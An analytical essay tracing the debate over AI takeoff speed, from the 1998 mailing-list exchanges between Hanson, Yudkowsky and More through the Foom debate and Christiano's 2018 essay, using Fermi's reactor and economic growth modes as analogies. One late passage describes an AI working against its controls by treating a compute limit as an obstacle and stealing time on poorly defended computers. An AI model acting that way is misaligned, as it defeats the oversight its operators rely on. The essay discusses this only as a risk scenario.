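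Hanson thought this was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he attacked its central assumption, that the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the thinking done. He pointed out that the assumption fails if it refers to the thinking of all humanity, because the population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not shrunk in proportion. He argued that it also fails if it refers only to people who work on hardware. He believed their numbers had grown over half a century without a proportionate effect on the doubling time, though he asked whether anyone had the figures. He also doubted that doubling their number next year would halve the doubling time.

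This evidence is about the number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's model is about their speed. A team twice as large may duplicate work and spend more time in meetings, but a team that works twice as fast has neither problem. A chip company would progress twice as fast, more or less by definition, if everything in it ran at double speed, including the factories. But faster computers would speed up only the thinking. Yudkowsky's series also requires every new generation of chips to be built and tested faster, and his essay gives no reason to expect that.

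In reply, Yudkowsky called the series an illustration of positive feedback and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He had no justification for extending the doubling time forever or for assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still regarded the series as a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

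Damien Sullivan, another commentator, observed that engineers already used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that anyone could design current chips without their predecessors. The obvious next step was to let computers come up with the ideas too. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he asked. "I don't see why." Chip design was then the best working example of machines helping to make better machines, and it had produced a steady doubling time.

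### Harder problems, slower institutions

Hanson explained the steady doubling by arguing that the problems get harder. In his comment for the symposium, he considers an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer finishes it sooner each time. Suppose the first round takes a month. Infinitely many rounds would then take 101 months in total, so the engineer's intelligence would become infinite in less than nine years, even though each round adds only 1%.

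But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the return to further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average IQ scores rose greatly but steadily over the twentieth century as people learned better ways to teach and think. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder at the same time.

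These cases show that an improver can keep getting better without speeding up, so anyone who expects acceleration needs a reason to think that the difficulty of finding improvements will grow more slowly than the ability to find them. Because the cases all involve people, whose brains stay much the same while their tools and training improve, they do not show how quickly improvements to an AI's own program would become harder to find.

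Hanson also separated a jump in output from a rise in the growth rate. If every calculation suddenly took half as long, some kinds of production would become cheaper and the world would get a one-time increase in wealth. Growth would then continue at the old percentage rate from a higher level. He allowed that growth might speed up as the economy gets bigger, but said that this had been happening for millennia and was no reason to expect more than the historical trend. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson estimated from that trend that a change to a much faster mode of growth was roughly a century and a half away, and considered what a technology would need to bring it forward. He later clarified on the list that his criticism was that advocates of a singularity had not made clear what it was or offered a coherent argument for it. He was not denying that one could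 happen.

More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he did not see why superintelligence should follow quickly. Cognitive scientists, he wrote, are human-level minds already working on intelligence, and they have not produced anything smarter than themselves. He also argued that a very fast AI would still have to wait for experiments and cooperate with slower minds, and that large improvements in intelligence might take it years, decades or even centuries.

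Faster thinking would speed up research more than Max More allowed. If human researchers needed fifty years to find a better design, minds running a thousand times as fast would need about eighteen days. But experiments, as he pointed out, would still slow them down. If a tenth of those fifty years went on waiting for results that couldn't be hurried, the fast minds would still need about five years. The delay therefore depends far more on how much of the work is waiting than on how fast the machines think.

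More's other objection applies even if superintelligence appears overnight. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. A few superintelligences would make little difference to the growth of the whole economy. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around the computers. He therefore expected change to accelerate but come nowhere near vertical, and wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quoted him as still expecting a surge, which might trail off.

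Bostrom's comment suggests a way around slow physical change. He thought superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the brain, and he guessed that researchers with enough hardware might find the software needed for superintelligence in as little as a few years. They might also scan outstanding human brains and run the copies at higher speed.

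Bostrom expected nanotechnology alone to bring rapid progress but no singularity, because people would still have to design enormously complex machines, and it would be several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. Vinge agreed, and thought that progress would level off. Superintelligence alone could still bring a singularity, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. Much of the disagreement between More and the advocates of a jump was therefore about nanotechnology. More made an exception for a world in which full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence.

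### Seed AI

By September 1998 Yudkowsky was basing his argument on software. He announced on the list a half-finished design called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which described a "seed AI" (Yudkowsky, 1998). In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he explains that a seed AI starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again.

Yudkowsky's fullest account of how this would go, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), was a reply to More. It relates three quantities, which are power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware available to the AI, which stays fixed or capped in the short term. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware. More intelligence allows the AI to improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence. The AI hits a bottleneck when extra intelligence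 brings almost no extra efficiency. The Transcend Point, his name for a feedback threshold, is where each gain in intelligence brings enough efficiency for another gain at least as large.

Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would get stuck before it understood its own architecture, the overall design of its program. Understanding it would let the AI write new abilities instead of only tuning the parts it had. He based this on the history of Eurisko, whose great weakness, he says, was that it could not program new fields for itself. Once the AI understood its architecture, he thought, it would probably "go all the way".

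He doubted that it would stop at human level, since a machine with human abilities would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997. Such a player could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, know the result of a million moves. An AI might perceive computer code as directly as people see shapes, and would then program far better than the people who made it.

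Yet he found a stronger version of More's objection than More had given. All people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that minds of every kind get stuck there. He answered that people do not design their own brains. Their genes set up the process that wires them, and if anything is stuck, it is that process. This explains, without assuming a universal limit, why human intelligence has stayed where it is, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would get past that level more easily.

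He also conceded that the amount of hardware could decide the matter. If the first seed AI were so badly written that it needed a hundred times the power of a brain, each improvement to its code would free much of that hardware for further thinking, and it would improve quickly. If human programmers did a good job and the AI ran at human level on a tenth of a brain's power, it might have little left to gain. It could then stay at that level for years while hardware doubled two or three times, though he wrote, "I think ten years is the upper limit."

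Yudkowsky's other estimates were much shorter. In his comment for Hanson, he had written that the final stage could take a fraction of a second. On the list, he said that with the computing power of a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce a superhuman AI within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. These estimates cover different parts of the process, but the ten-year stall alone is enough to turn a hard takeoff into a soft one. By April 2002, when Yudkowsky was working at the Singularity Institute, another list member had summarised the "hardest takeoff" as one in which an AI writes all the necessary software in the last few minutes. Yudkowsky's reply disputed other parts of the scenario but did not mention that timing.

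*The Plan to Singularity* set 2010, and preferably 2005, as the target for building a seed AI, so that it would arrive before destructive uses of nanotechnology. Nobody built one by then. When Hanson asked Yudkowsky where his conclusions came from, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work", though the design had never run. The missed target weakens that basis for accepting the feedback argument but, as with Good's dates, does not refute the argument itself.

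### Snaps and bottlenecks

His most direct argument for a jump is in the same post of 8 September. He says a seed AI would move through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and would improve slowly only when people helped it or gave it more hardware. Each gain in intelligence would either yield enough efficiency to produce the next gain or fall short, and he thought these two cases so unbalanced that a smooth path between them was unlikely.

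He was answering a post in which Hanson had appealed to the record of other kinds of growth. Hanson had noted that people tend to take the easy gains first, that big, easy gains are very rare, and that growth comes mainly from accumulating many small ones. Growth is also social, Hanson had argued, because the whole economy improves together. He had asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of big, easy improvements when nothing else has. Sandberg's comment for the symposium supports Hanson on the social point. A project in an advanced field may need specialists from many others, so a small group can hardly get far ahead of everybody else. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely is somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. An AI that could copy itself and learn every specialism might avoid this limit, but it would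 first need to be competent in all of them.

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's examples had the wrong structure. Evolution improved the human brain, so one thing improved another. A seed AI would improve itself. Even if people took over their own genetics, so that the two improved each other, he expected a very different path from a seed AI's. A few days later, he described enhancing human intelligence as a slow cycle with two stages, technology improving minds and minds improving technology, whereas pure AI would need only one.

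This is a good argument against relying on biological evolution, which had no help from the minds it produced. It works less well against Hanson's economic examples, since people have long used their knowledge to improve the schools, tools and institutions that produce more knowledge. A seed AI would not be a pure case of C improving C either, if it also needed better chips. In Yudkowsky's own account, the AI goes on to raise its power as well as its efficiency, which requires changes beyond its own code. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the loop the AI can complete without waiting for anything else.

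Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about the history of AI. Yudkowsky saw a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures", such as the speech-understanding system Hearsay II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Eurisko. Hanson answered, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, that half a dozen big insights would fit on one short page, so anyone who had read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He said this was very far from the case. Neural networks did turn out to be a big win, but by a route that Yudkowsky had treated as an exception, in which the principles are right but progress is slow until there is more computing power.

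Yudkowsky cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as a precedent in nature, calling it "a very sharp event". He accepted Hanson's picture of gradual gains for the past 50,000 years of human genetic evolution, but thought that over longer periods species stayed the same for ages and then changed suddenly. An event that looks sharp on a chart of human evolution may still have taken thousands of years. Nine days later Yudkowsky gave up the precedent, writing that reasoning by analogy was worthless whether it favoured the singularity or not. Asked which other kinds of growth he would accept as relevant, including economic growth, scientific progress and the growth of cities, he answered "None, of course".

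In the same post he listed assumptions that arguments for a singularity usually need, adding that they need only some of them:

- Better minds than ours are possible, given unlimited processing power.
- People can match the brain's processing power with technology and then program an AI.
- Software can exceed human intelligence on less computing power than a brain uses, at least in designing computers or efficient programs.
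- Some technology, such as nanotechnology, can produce massive computing power in a short time.
- Above a certain level, an intelligence can rapidly improve itself or design a successor, in steps that sustain themselves.
- Surgeons or genetic engineers can enhance human intelligence.
- People can connect brains to computer processors.
- A human brain, or a community of them, can run on faster processors.

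Several of these are claims about what is possible, and a sceptic like Hanson could accept most of them. But the fifth includes the word "rapidly", which assumes the point that Hanson and More were disputing, so the list cannot settle the dispute. Yudkowsky also named the objections he could not answer, including nuclear war and superintelligences that kill themselves or leave the universe. He did not include the possibility that each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

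### Does a loop that sustains itself have to be fast?

Yudkowsky's either-or is about whether each gain leads to another. How quickly the gains come is a separate question, as a model that Hanson suggested near the end of September shows. As Yudkowsky quotes it, an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails completely or makes the AI 10% better. A better AI can carry out ideas faster, and perhaps judge them faster too. But the AI will sensibly start with the easiest and most promising ideas, which works against this speedup.

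If each success makes the AI work 10% faster and the first success takes a month, the timing of later successes depends on how much extra work it takes to find each one.

| Work needed for each new success | Time until the AI is 10 times as fast | Time until it is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the last | 10 months | Just under 11 months |
| 10% more than for the last | 25 months | 49 months |
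| 21% more than for the last | 8 years | 88 years |

The reaction sustains itself in every row, since each 10% gain leads to another without outside help or any ceiling. Only the top row has a sudden jump, with successes coming faster and faster until the equation reaches infinity at eleven months. In the middle row, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so each success takes exactly a month and growth is exponential, much as in Sullivan's account of chip design. In the bottom row, each success takes 10% longer than the one before, so growth is linear, with the AI gaining about the same amount of speed every month.

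Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a month is too long. If the AI only had to rewrite its own code and the first success took an hour, even the bottom row would reach a hundredfold gain in 44 days. But the suddenness would then come from an assumption about how long a round takes, not from the either-or, because the slope he uses to define a bottleneck relates efficiency to intelligence, not to time.

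His point about balance has the same limitation. It would be a coincidence if an AI sat exactly on the line between a reaction that dies out and one that keeps going, but a reaction above that line can still be slow. The change could then be abrupt without being fast, like the boiling of a pan of water. He came close to saying this himself when he admitted, just after the sentence about sustaining the reaction, that people might be able to watch the snap "in slow motion".

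Neither side in 1998 had measured how quickly improvements to an AI become harder to find, or how long each round of improvement would take. Hanson had asked for figures on chip designers, but the posts selected from the debate contain none. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that people on each side write down a curve for the return on investment in intelligence and state which historical observations would prove other curves wrong.

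## Is a self-improving AI like a nuclear chain reaction?

Ten years after the mailing-list debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter again in a long series of blog posts, which became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. This time Yudkowsky had a physical example of a threshold, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built in Chicago in 1942 (*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky, 2008). They enlarged it one ordinary layer of bricks at a time, and between layers 56 and 57 it became able to sustain a chain reaction.

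### Fermi's pile

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The rest escape from the pile or are absorbed by material that doesn't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. As with rounds of self-improvement, the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Physicists call a pile critical when k reaches 1.

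A bigger pile has a higher k, because a neutron is more likely to hit uranium before it escapes. Each layer of graphite and uranium was about four inches thick, so k rose smoothly as the pile grew. Readings from a detector at the centre, given in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), show that the number of neutrons did not rise smoothly.

| Layers | Counts per minute | Effective radius squared ÷ counts |
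|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | No value |

In every row but the last, k was below 1. The detector still counted neutrons because uranium gives off a few spontaneously, and each of these starts a chain that eventually dies out. The chains get longer as k approaches 1. In the simplest case, the count settles at 1 ÷ (1 − k) times the level the spontaneous neutrons would produce alone, or 10 times at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99.

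Fermi predicted the threshold from the last column, which falls to zero when the pile becomes critical. He extended the curve and saw that this would happen at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, with strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in the pile to hold k below 1. On 2 December they pulled out the last strip in stages. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each pull, until Fermi announced that the next one would make it climb without levelling off, and it did. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

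The reaction then doubled about once a minute, according to Fermi. Yudkowsky says it doubled every two minutes, perhaps because Fermi also mentions a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Physicists normally use that term for the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, defines it as the doubling time. Yudkowsky also says that the run lasted 28 minutes, while Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says it lasted four and a half minutes, at about half a watt. On any of these figures, people had time to watch the reaction and stop it.

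They had time because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, come out almost instantly, but about 0.6% come seconds later, when fragments of the split atoms decay. Yudkowsky calculates that the prompt neutrons alone gave the pile a k of only 0.9946. The reaction therefore needed the delayed neutrons to keep going, and it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, describes a reaction of that kind as explosive in character. In a nuclear weapon, k might be about 2.3.

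### From neutrons to ideas

In 2008, Yudkowsky left readers to work out the "inexact analogy" between a nuclear chain reaction and self-improving AI. His 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives part of the answer, and the rest follows fairly naturally.

| In the pile | In AI research |
|---|---|
| A neutron | An improvement to an AI system |
| k | The number of further improvements, of similar size, that each one leads to |
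| Spontaneous neutrons | Improvements that human researchers make unaided |
| Another layer | More computing power, or an AI that is better at research |
| Prompt neutrons | Gains the AI can use at once, such as better code or rented computers |
| Delayed neutrons | Gains that have to wait for new chip factories or long experiments |
| Cadmium strips | Limits that people put on the use of AI in research |

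Suppose human researchers add one point to an AI's ability every round, and each point gained in one round lets the AI itself add k points in the next. The gain per round then depends on k as follows.

| Round | Gain when k = 0.99 | Gain when k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 points | 10.5 points |
| 100 | 63 points | 170 points |
| 500 | 99 points | About 14,400 points |

With k at 0.99, the AI never gains more than 100 points in a round, but with k at 1.01 there is no limit to what it can gain. By round 500, the two systems behave very differently. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to see that a two per cent change in one number produces this difference.

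The example also helps the other side, because the two systems are hard to tell apart after ten rounds. Fermi noticed the same thing in the pile. Just below the critical point, the count took a long time to settle, and just above it the count rose slowly. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. People would therefore not notice the day the threshold was crossed. How soon they noticed would depend on how far k rose above 1 and how long each round lasted.

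There would also be signs before k reached 1. With k at 0.5, the gains in the example settle at two points a round, one from people and one from the AI. With k at 0.9, they settle at ten points, nine of them from the AI. Once the gains have settled, the AI's share of progress equals k, so researchers who could measure that share could follow its approach to 1, as Fermi followed the figure in his last column. The pile is therefore a poor precedent for a jump without warning, but it does show how people could fail to foresee one if they didn't know which figure to plot.

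Delayed neutrons also complicate the comparison. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses the narrow margin between a useful reactor and an explosion. If k rises about 0.65% above the critical point of 1, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. The margin is narrow only because so few of uranium's neutrons are delayed. If half the gains in AI research had to wait for new chips or slow experiments, the quick gains could not sustain a reaction by themselves until k reached 2. Nobody has shown that, in AI, the point where quick gains are enough by themselves is close to the critical point.

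### The keyhole

In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky returned to his 1998 argument that self-improvement should either stall or run away. He compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which turns linear growth into exponential growth. He argued that a soft takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky's equation for reinvestment, in which the rate of growth is m times the present level, gives ordinary exponential growth for every positive value of m, so it has no threshold between slow and fast growth. The objection is correct, but Yudkowsky made a stronger version of his argument in a reply to another reader. There he defined the keyhole relative to people, as the narrow range of speeds at which an AI would improve fast enough to matter but slowly enough for people to keep up. He saw no reason why an AI should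 land in that range.

Phil, the reader he was answering, argued that an AI's speed is not a random draw from all possible speeds, because people would do the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and it would still rely on them to build its parts. Phil was asking only about the first year or decade. His argument seems right to me for that period, and the pile seems to support it too, because the slow part of the process sets the pace until the fast part can run alone.

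### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky drew a separate argument from biology. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material, and their lines separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. He guessed that one improvement had led to another in our ancestors. Getting better at predicting other individuals might have led to better self-understanding, then to language and politics, where outwitting rivals would have been an advantage. He admitted that the order is hard to determine from fossils. Natural selection did not have to speed up for this to happen, because each improvement could have made the next one easier.

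He took the result as a sign that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when its last gear is added. But he wrote that the evidence suggests this only "lightly", because the two lines had been separate long enough for a good deal of biological change.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is an argument for a capability threshold, whereas the nuclear pile illustrates a feedback threshold. People with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so the practical effects of greater ability appeared long after the ability itself. With an AI the delay might be much shorter, because it can think at a computer's speed and start with what people already know, but the comparison with chimpanzees can't tell us how much shorter.

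### Hanson's tool companies

Hanson began his side of the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools useful for making each other. It will keep the best results to itself until it is far enough ahead to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and why anyone should find it more plausible when a small team of AIs carried it out. He wrote that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that favourable bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

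The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to a thousand computer professionals. It understood what computers, the most powerful invention of the century, could do, and it had a head start of years. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

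If AI is like this, its ability will come from a lot of accumulated knowledge and many modest techniques, with little contribution from any one clever architecture. Ideas would also spread. Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the leader gets ahead of its rivals, such as how much quality depends on a few crucial choices and how easily rivals can learn what the leader is doing. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated all the others. The gains from farming and industry spread far more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, illustrates his view with mechanical gears leading to steam engines, and steam engines to railways.

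Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's conditions and added some of his own, including "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes something it can use to improve itself. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

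They disagreed about what the historical record can tell us. Engelbart could give his engineers better screens but couldn't enlarge their brains. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2013 that people gained from farming, science and computers but couldn't use those gains to speed up their neurons or redesign their brains. This is a good reason not to predict an AI's growth directly from the economy's. But it doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from improving itself, so it can't show that those gains would be much larger.

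Hanson's argument about leaks addresses a narrower question than his argument about small insights. If every laboratory soon learns what the others have discovered, no single project is likely to take over the world, but the whole field might still pass the threshold together. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson himself expected a very fast transition, in which machine intelligence would shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year.

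### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates the whole dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". These returns are how much more thinking an AI can do after it uses its thinking to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers. One possible answer is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is in effect that a gain in intelligence always makes possible a proportionate gain in the next system. Yudkowsky describes three others and matches each to a value of k.

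In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For many problems in computer science, performance grows only with the logarithm of the computing effort. If a million units of effort give a performance of 6 (the base-10 logarithm of a million), and the AI adds those 6 units to its effort, performance rises to about 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing. Even millions of artificial von Neumanns would then accomplish little more than one, and might not be worth what they cost.

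In "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The world is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they gain, and its growth has been roughly exponential for decades. Perhaps intelligence running on silicon would not change that pattern. AI would do a small part of the economy's thinking at first and a larger part as it got cheaper, so growth would speed up gradually.

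The third case is the "intelligence explosion", in which quick gains alone put k far above 1. The AI rewrites its software or gets hold of vastly more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time these gains run out, it can work out how proteins fold, and it uses proteins to make molecular machines and then faster processors. The scenario treats progress on protein folding as a result of the explosion, but AlphaFold 2, a specialised system from the AI company DeepMind, made a large advance on the problem in 2020 through ordinary engineering, without improving itself. An AI would still have to do much more to build the machines.

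Yudkowsky's evidence for the third case is again from human evolution. If intelligence grew only with the logarithm of the effort, each advance should have taken far longer than the one before. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified" but maintains that a more careful version reaches roughly the same conclusion. *New report*, an online summary of the paper, mentions the main complication, which is that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger. In that case the effort per year was rising, and steady progress would be compatible with some decline in returns. The fossils are much stronger evidence against a severe logarithmic law than for an explosion.

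The paper also says the three cases are points on a spectrum that combines several separate quantities into one. I think this is its most useful caution, because people on both sides had been arguing about "k" as if its size, its speed and whether it is located in one project or many were a single question.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano set out his case against a sudden jump in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He described the opposing view as one in which economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected very powerful AI to come first and speed up growth a good deal, probably years before incredibly powerful AI arrived.

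Christiano defined slow takeoff precisely enough for people to bet on it. In his definition, quoted by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, output should double over eight years before it first doubles over two. Even in this slow takeoff, output would grow by about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, several times faster than the world economy grows now. Bostrom had used "slow" only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

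Christiano answered the argument from chimpanzees by saying that evolution had not selected them for even moderate ability at science or building machines, because they did not rely on it to survive. These abilities improved quickly once they began to help our ancestors survive. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should get moderately useful systems before extremely useful ones. On the feedback argument, he similarly thought that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it.

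Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then discussed it. Yudkowsky agreed that mediocre self-improvers would come first, but asked how long before. He wrote that there is a "very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor (k) of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He complained that Christiano's "before" seemed to mean five years when it might mean five days. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to his own argument. The time between those two values of k depends on how fast k is rising, and neither man had a measurement of that.

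His reply on chimpanzees was stronger. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life produced one that could eventually design nuclear plants. Designs in which a small change greatly increases ability therefore exist, and AI researchers might come across one. He thought Christiano had shown only that the circumstances were different, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress as though it needed no argument.

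He did concede that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are trying to build general ability. He also conceded that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, seems to follow a somewhat more gradual path. Developers use gradient descent to produce today's leading systems. Given both concessions, the chimpanzee argument shows that a sudden gain in generality is possible, but it is a weak guide to how likely one is under present methods.

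Yudkowsky also argued that an invention with 95% of a later one's ideas need not have 10% of its effect. He pointed out that no earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions a year before it. However, his examples are single products, while Christiano's claim was about the whole economy, where the effects of many products at different stages add up. Yudkowsky accepted that entire industries sometimes make money before developing their most important technology, but he thought this would not change the outcome, which he expected to be human extinction.

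Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly arguing about different quantities. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the end, because regulation and slow adoption would keep useful AI out of most of the economy, and then a far more capable system would bypass those barriers. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a related problem with Christiano's definition. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, it can improve steadily for years with little effect on total output, and the effect may become visible only when the AI is nearly transformative. The absence of an earlier four-year doubling would therefore not establish that the technology had jumped.

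Yudkowsky thought that systems such as AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 were already evidence against the gradual view. Christiano replied that, so far as Yudkowsky's views implied any predictions about 2015 to 2020, they had been "much more wrong than right".

### What the pile leaves out

Fermi's k depended on the materials and the size of the pile, and running the reaction hardly changed either. At half a watt, the pile split about 16 billion uranium atoms a second, out of some 10²⁹, so it was practically the same for the ten-thousandth generation of neutrons as for the first. Research uses up its opportunities much faster, because the same improvement can't be discovered twice. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2008 and suggested taking a broad enough view to estimate an average k, but an average is a poor guide if k is steadily falling.

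Suppose each improvement leads at first to 1.2 more of the same size, and this number, k, falls by 2% every round as the easy ideas run out. The gains grow for ten rounds and then shrink, and they total about 41 times the first one. If k had stayed at 1.2, the total would have reached nearly 1,200 times the first gain after thirty rounds and kept growing. In both cases, k starts well above the threshold of 1. A comment on *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 critique of Yudkowsky's models, suggests that k might fall because a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice.

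The process can still do great harm if k falls. In a nuclear weapon, the material flies apart and k drops below 1 within a tiny fraction of a second, but by then the bomb has released enough energy to destroy a city. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* makes the same general point, that every such process has limits but they need not be low. In AI research, k might even rise for a while, if each improvement increased the AI's ability to find the next one by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the search. Whether k rises or falls depends on the returns to research, and the physics of uranium doesn't help to measure those.

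Yudkowsky also had no theory comparable to Fermi's. A reader of the 2008 post remarked that Fermi, who trusted a worked-out model, sounded more like Hanson than like Yudkowsky. Another replied that Hanson's model was only a rough line through a few historical events. Both had a point. Neutrons are interchangeable, so a detector can count them, but discoveries differ so much that economists have trouble saying how many it takes to produce the next one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he did not intend to argue by analogy and was starting with a simple process on the way to a more complicated one.

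He also described a difference that makes AI the more dangerous of the two, which is that an AI might work against its controls. The bricks in Fermi's pile could not push out the cadmium control rods or rearrange themselves so that the rods absorbed fewer neutrons. But an AI trying to improve itself might treat a limit on its computing power as another problem to solve, for instance by stealing time on badly defended computers.

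## Has economic growth jumped to a faster phase before?

Fermi's pile is only an analogy for AI, but a lasting change in economic growth, another possible threshold, may have happened before. World output grew much faster after people took up farming, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. This record can be read as a few long phases of exponential growth with short transitions between them, or as growth that has accelerated along a single curve since prehistory. The first reading would give phase transitions but no singularity, while the second would give a singularity without a phase transition if the curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

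### Hanson's growth modes

The main case for separate phases comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He started with estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived mostly from population figures, then replaced the oldest estimates. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years. He measured output by how many people it could support at subsistence level.

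Hanson then fitted combinations of exponential curves to the series. He added four curves together in one version, but preferred another that used a formula to blend three, allowing each transition to be sharp or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, four curves added | When it became the largest | Doubling time, three curves blended | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
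| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | None | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. In the blended version, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. The transitions were short compared with the phases. In the added version, the unnamed mode covers the change from farming to industry, which took about 170 years after more than 6,000 years of farming.

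The blending formula is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the old economy's output and y is the new economy's. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is large, the total switches abruptly to whichever is bigger, and if a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. The best fit sets a to 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry gave farmers better methods. In the version he prefers, only the change to farming looks like an abrupt phase transition, and the data for that change are worse than for the change to industry.

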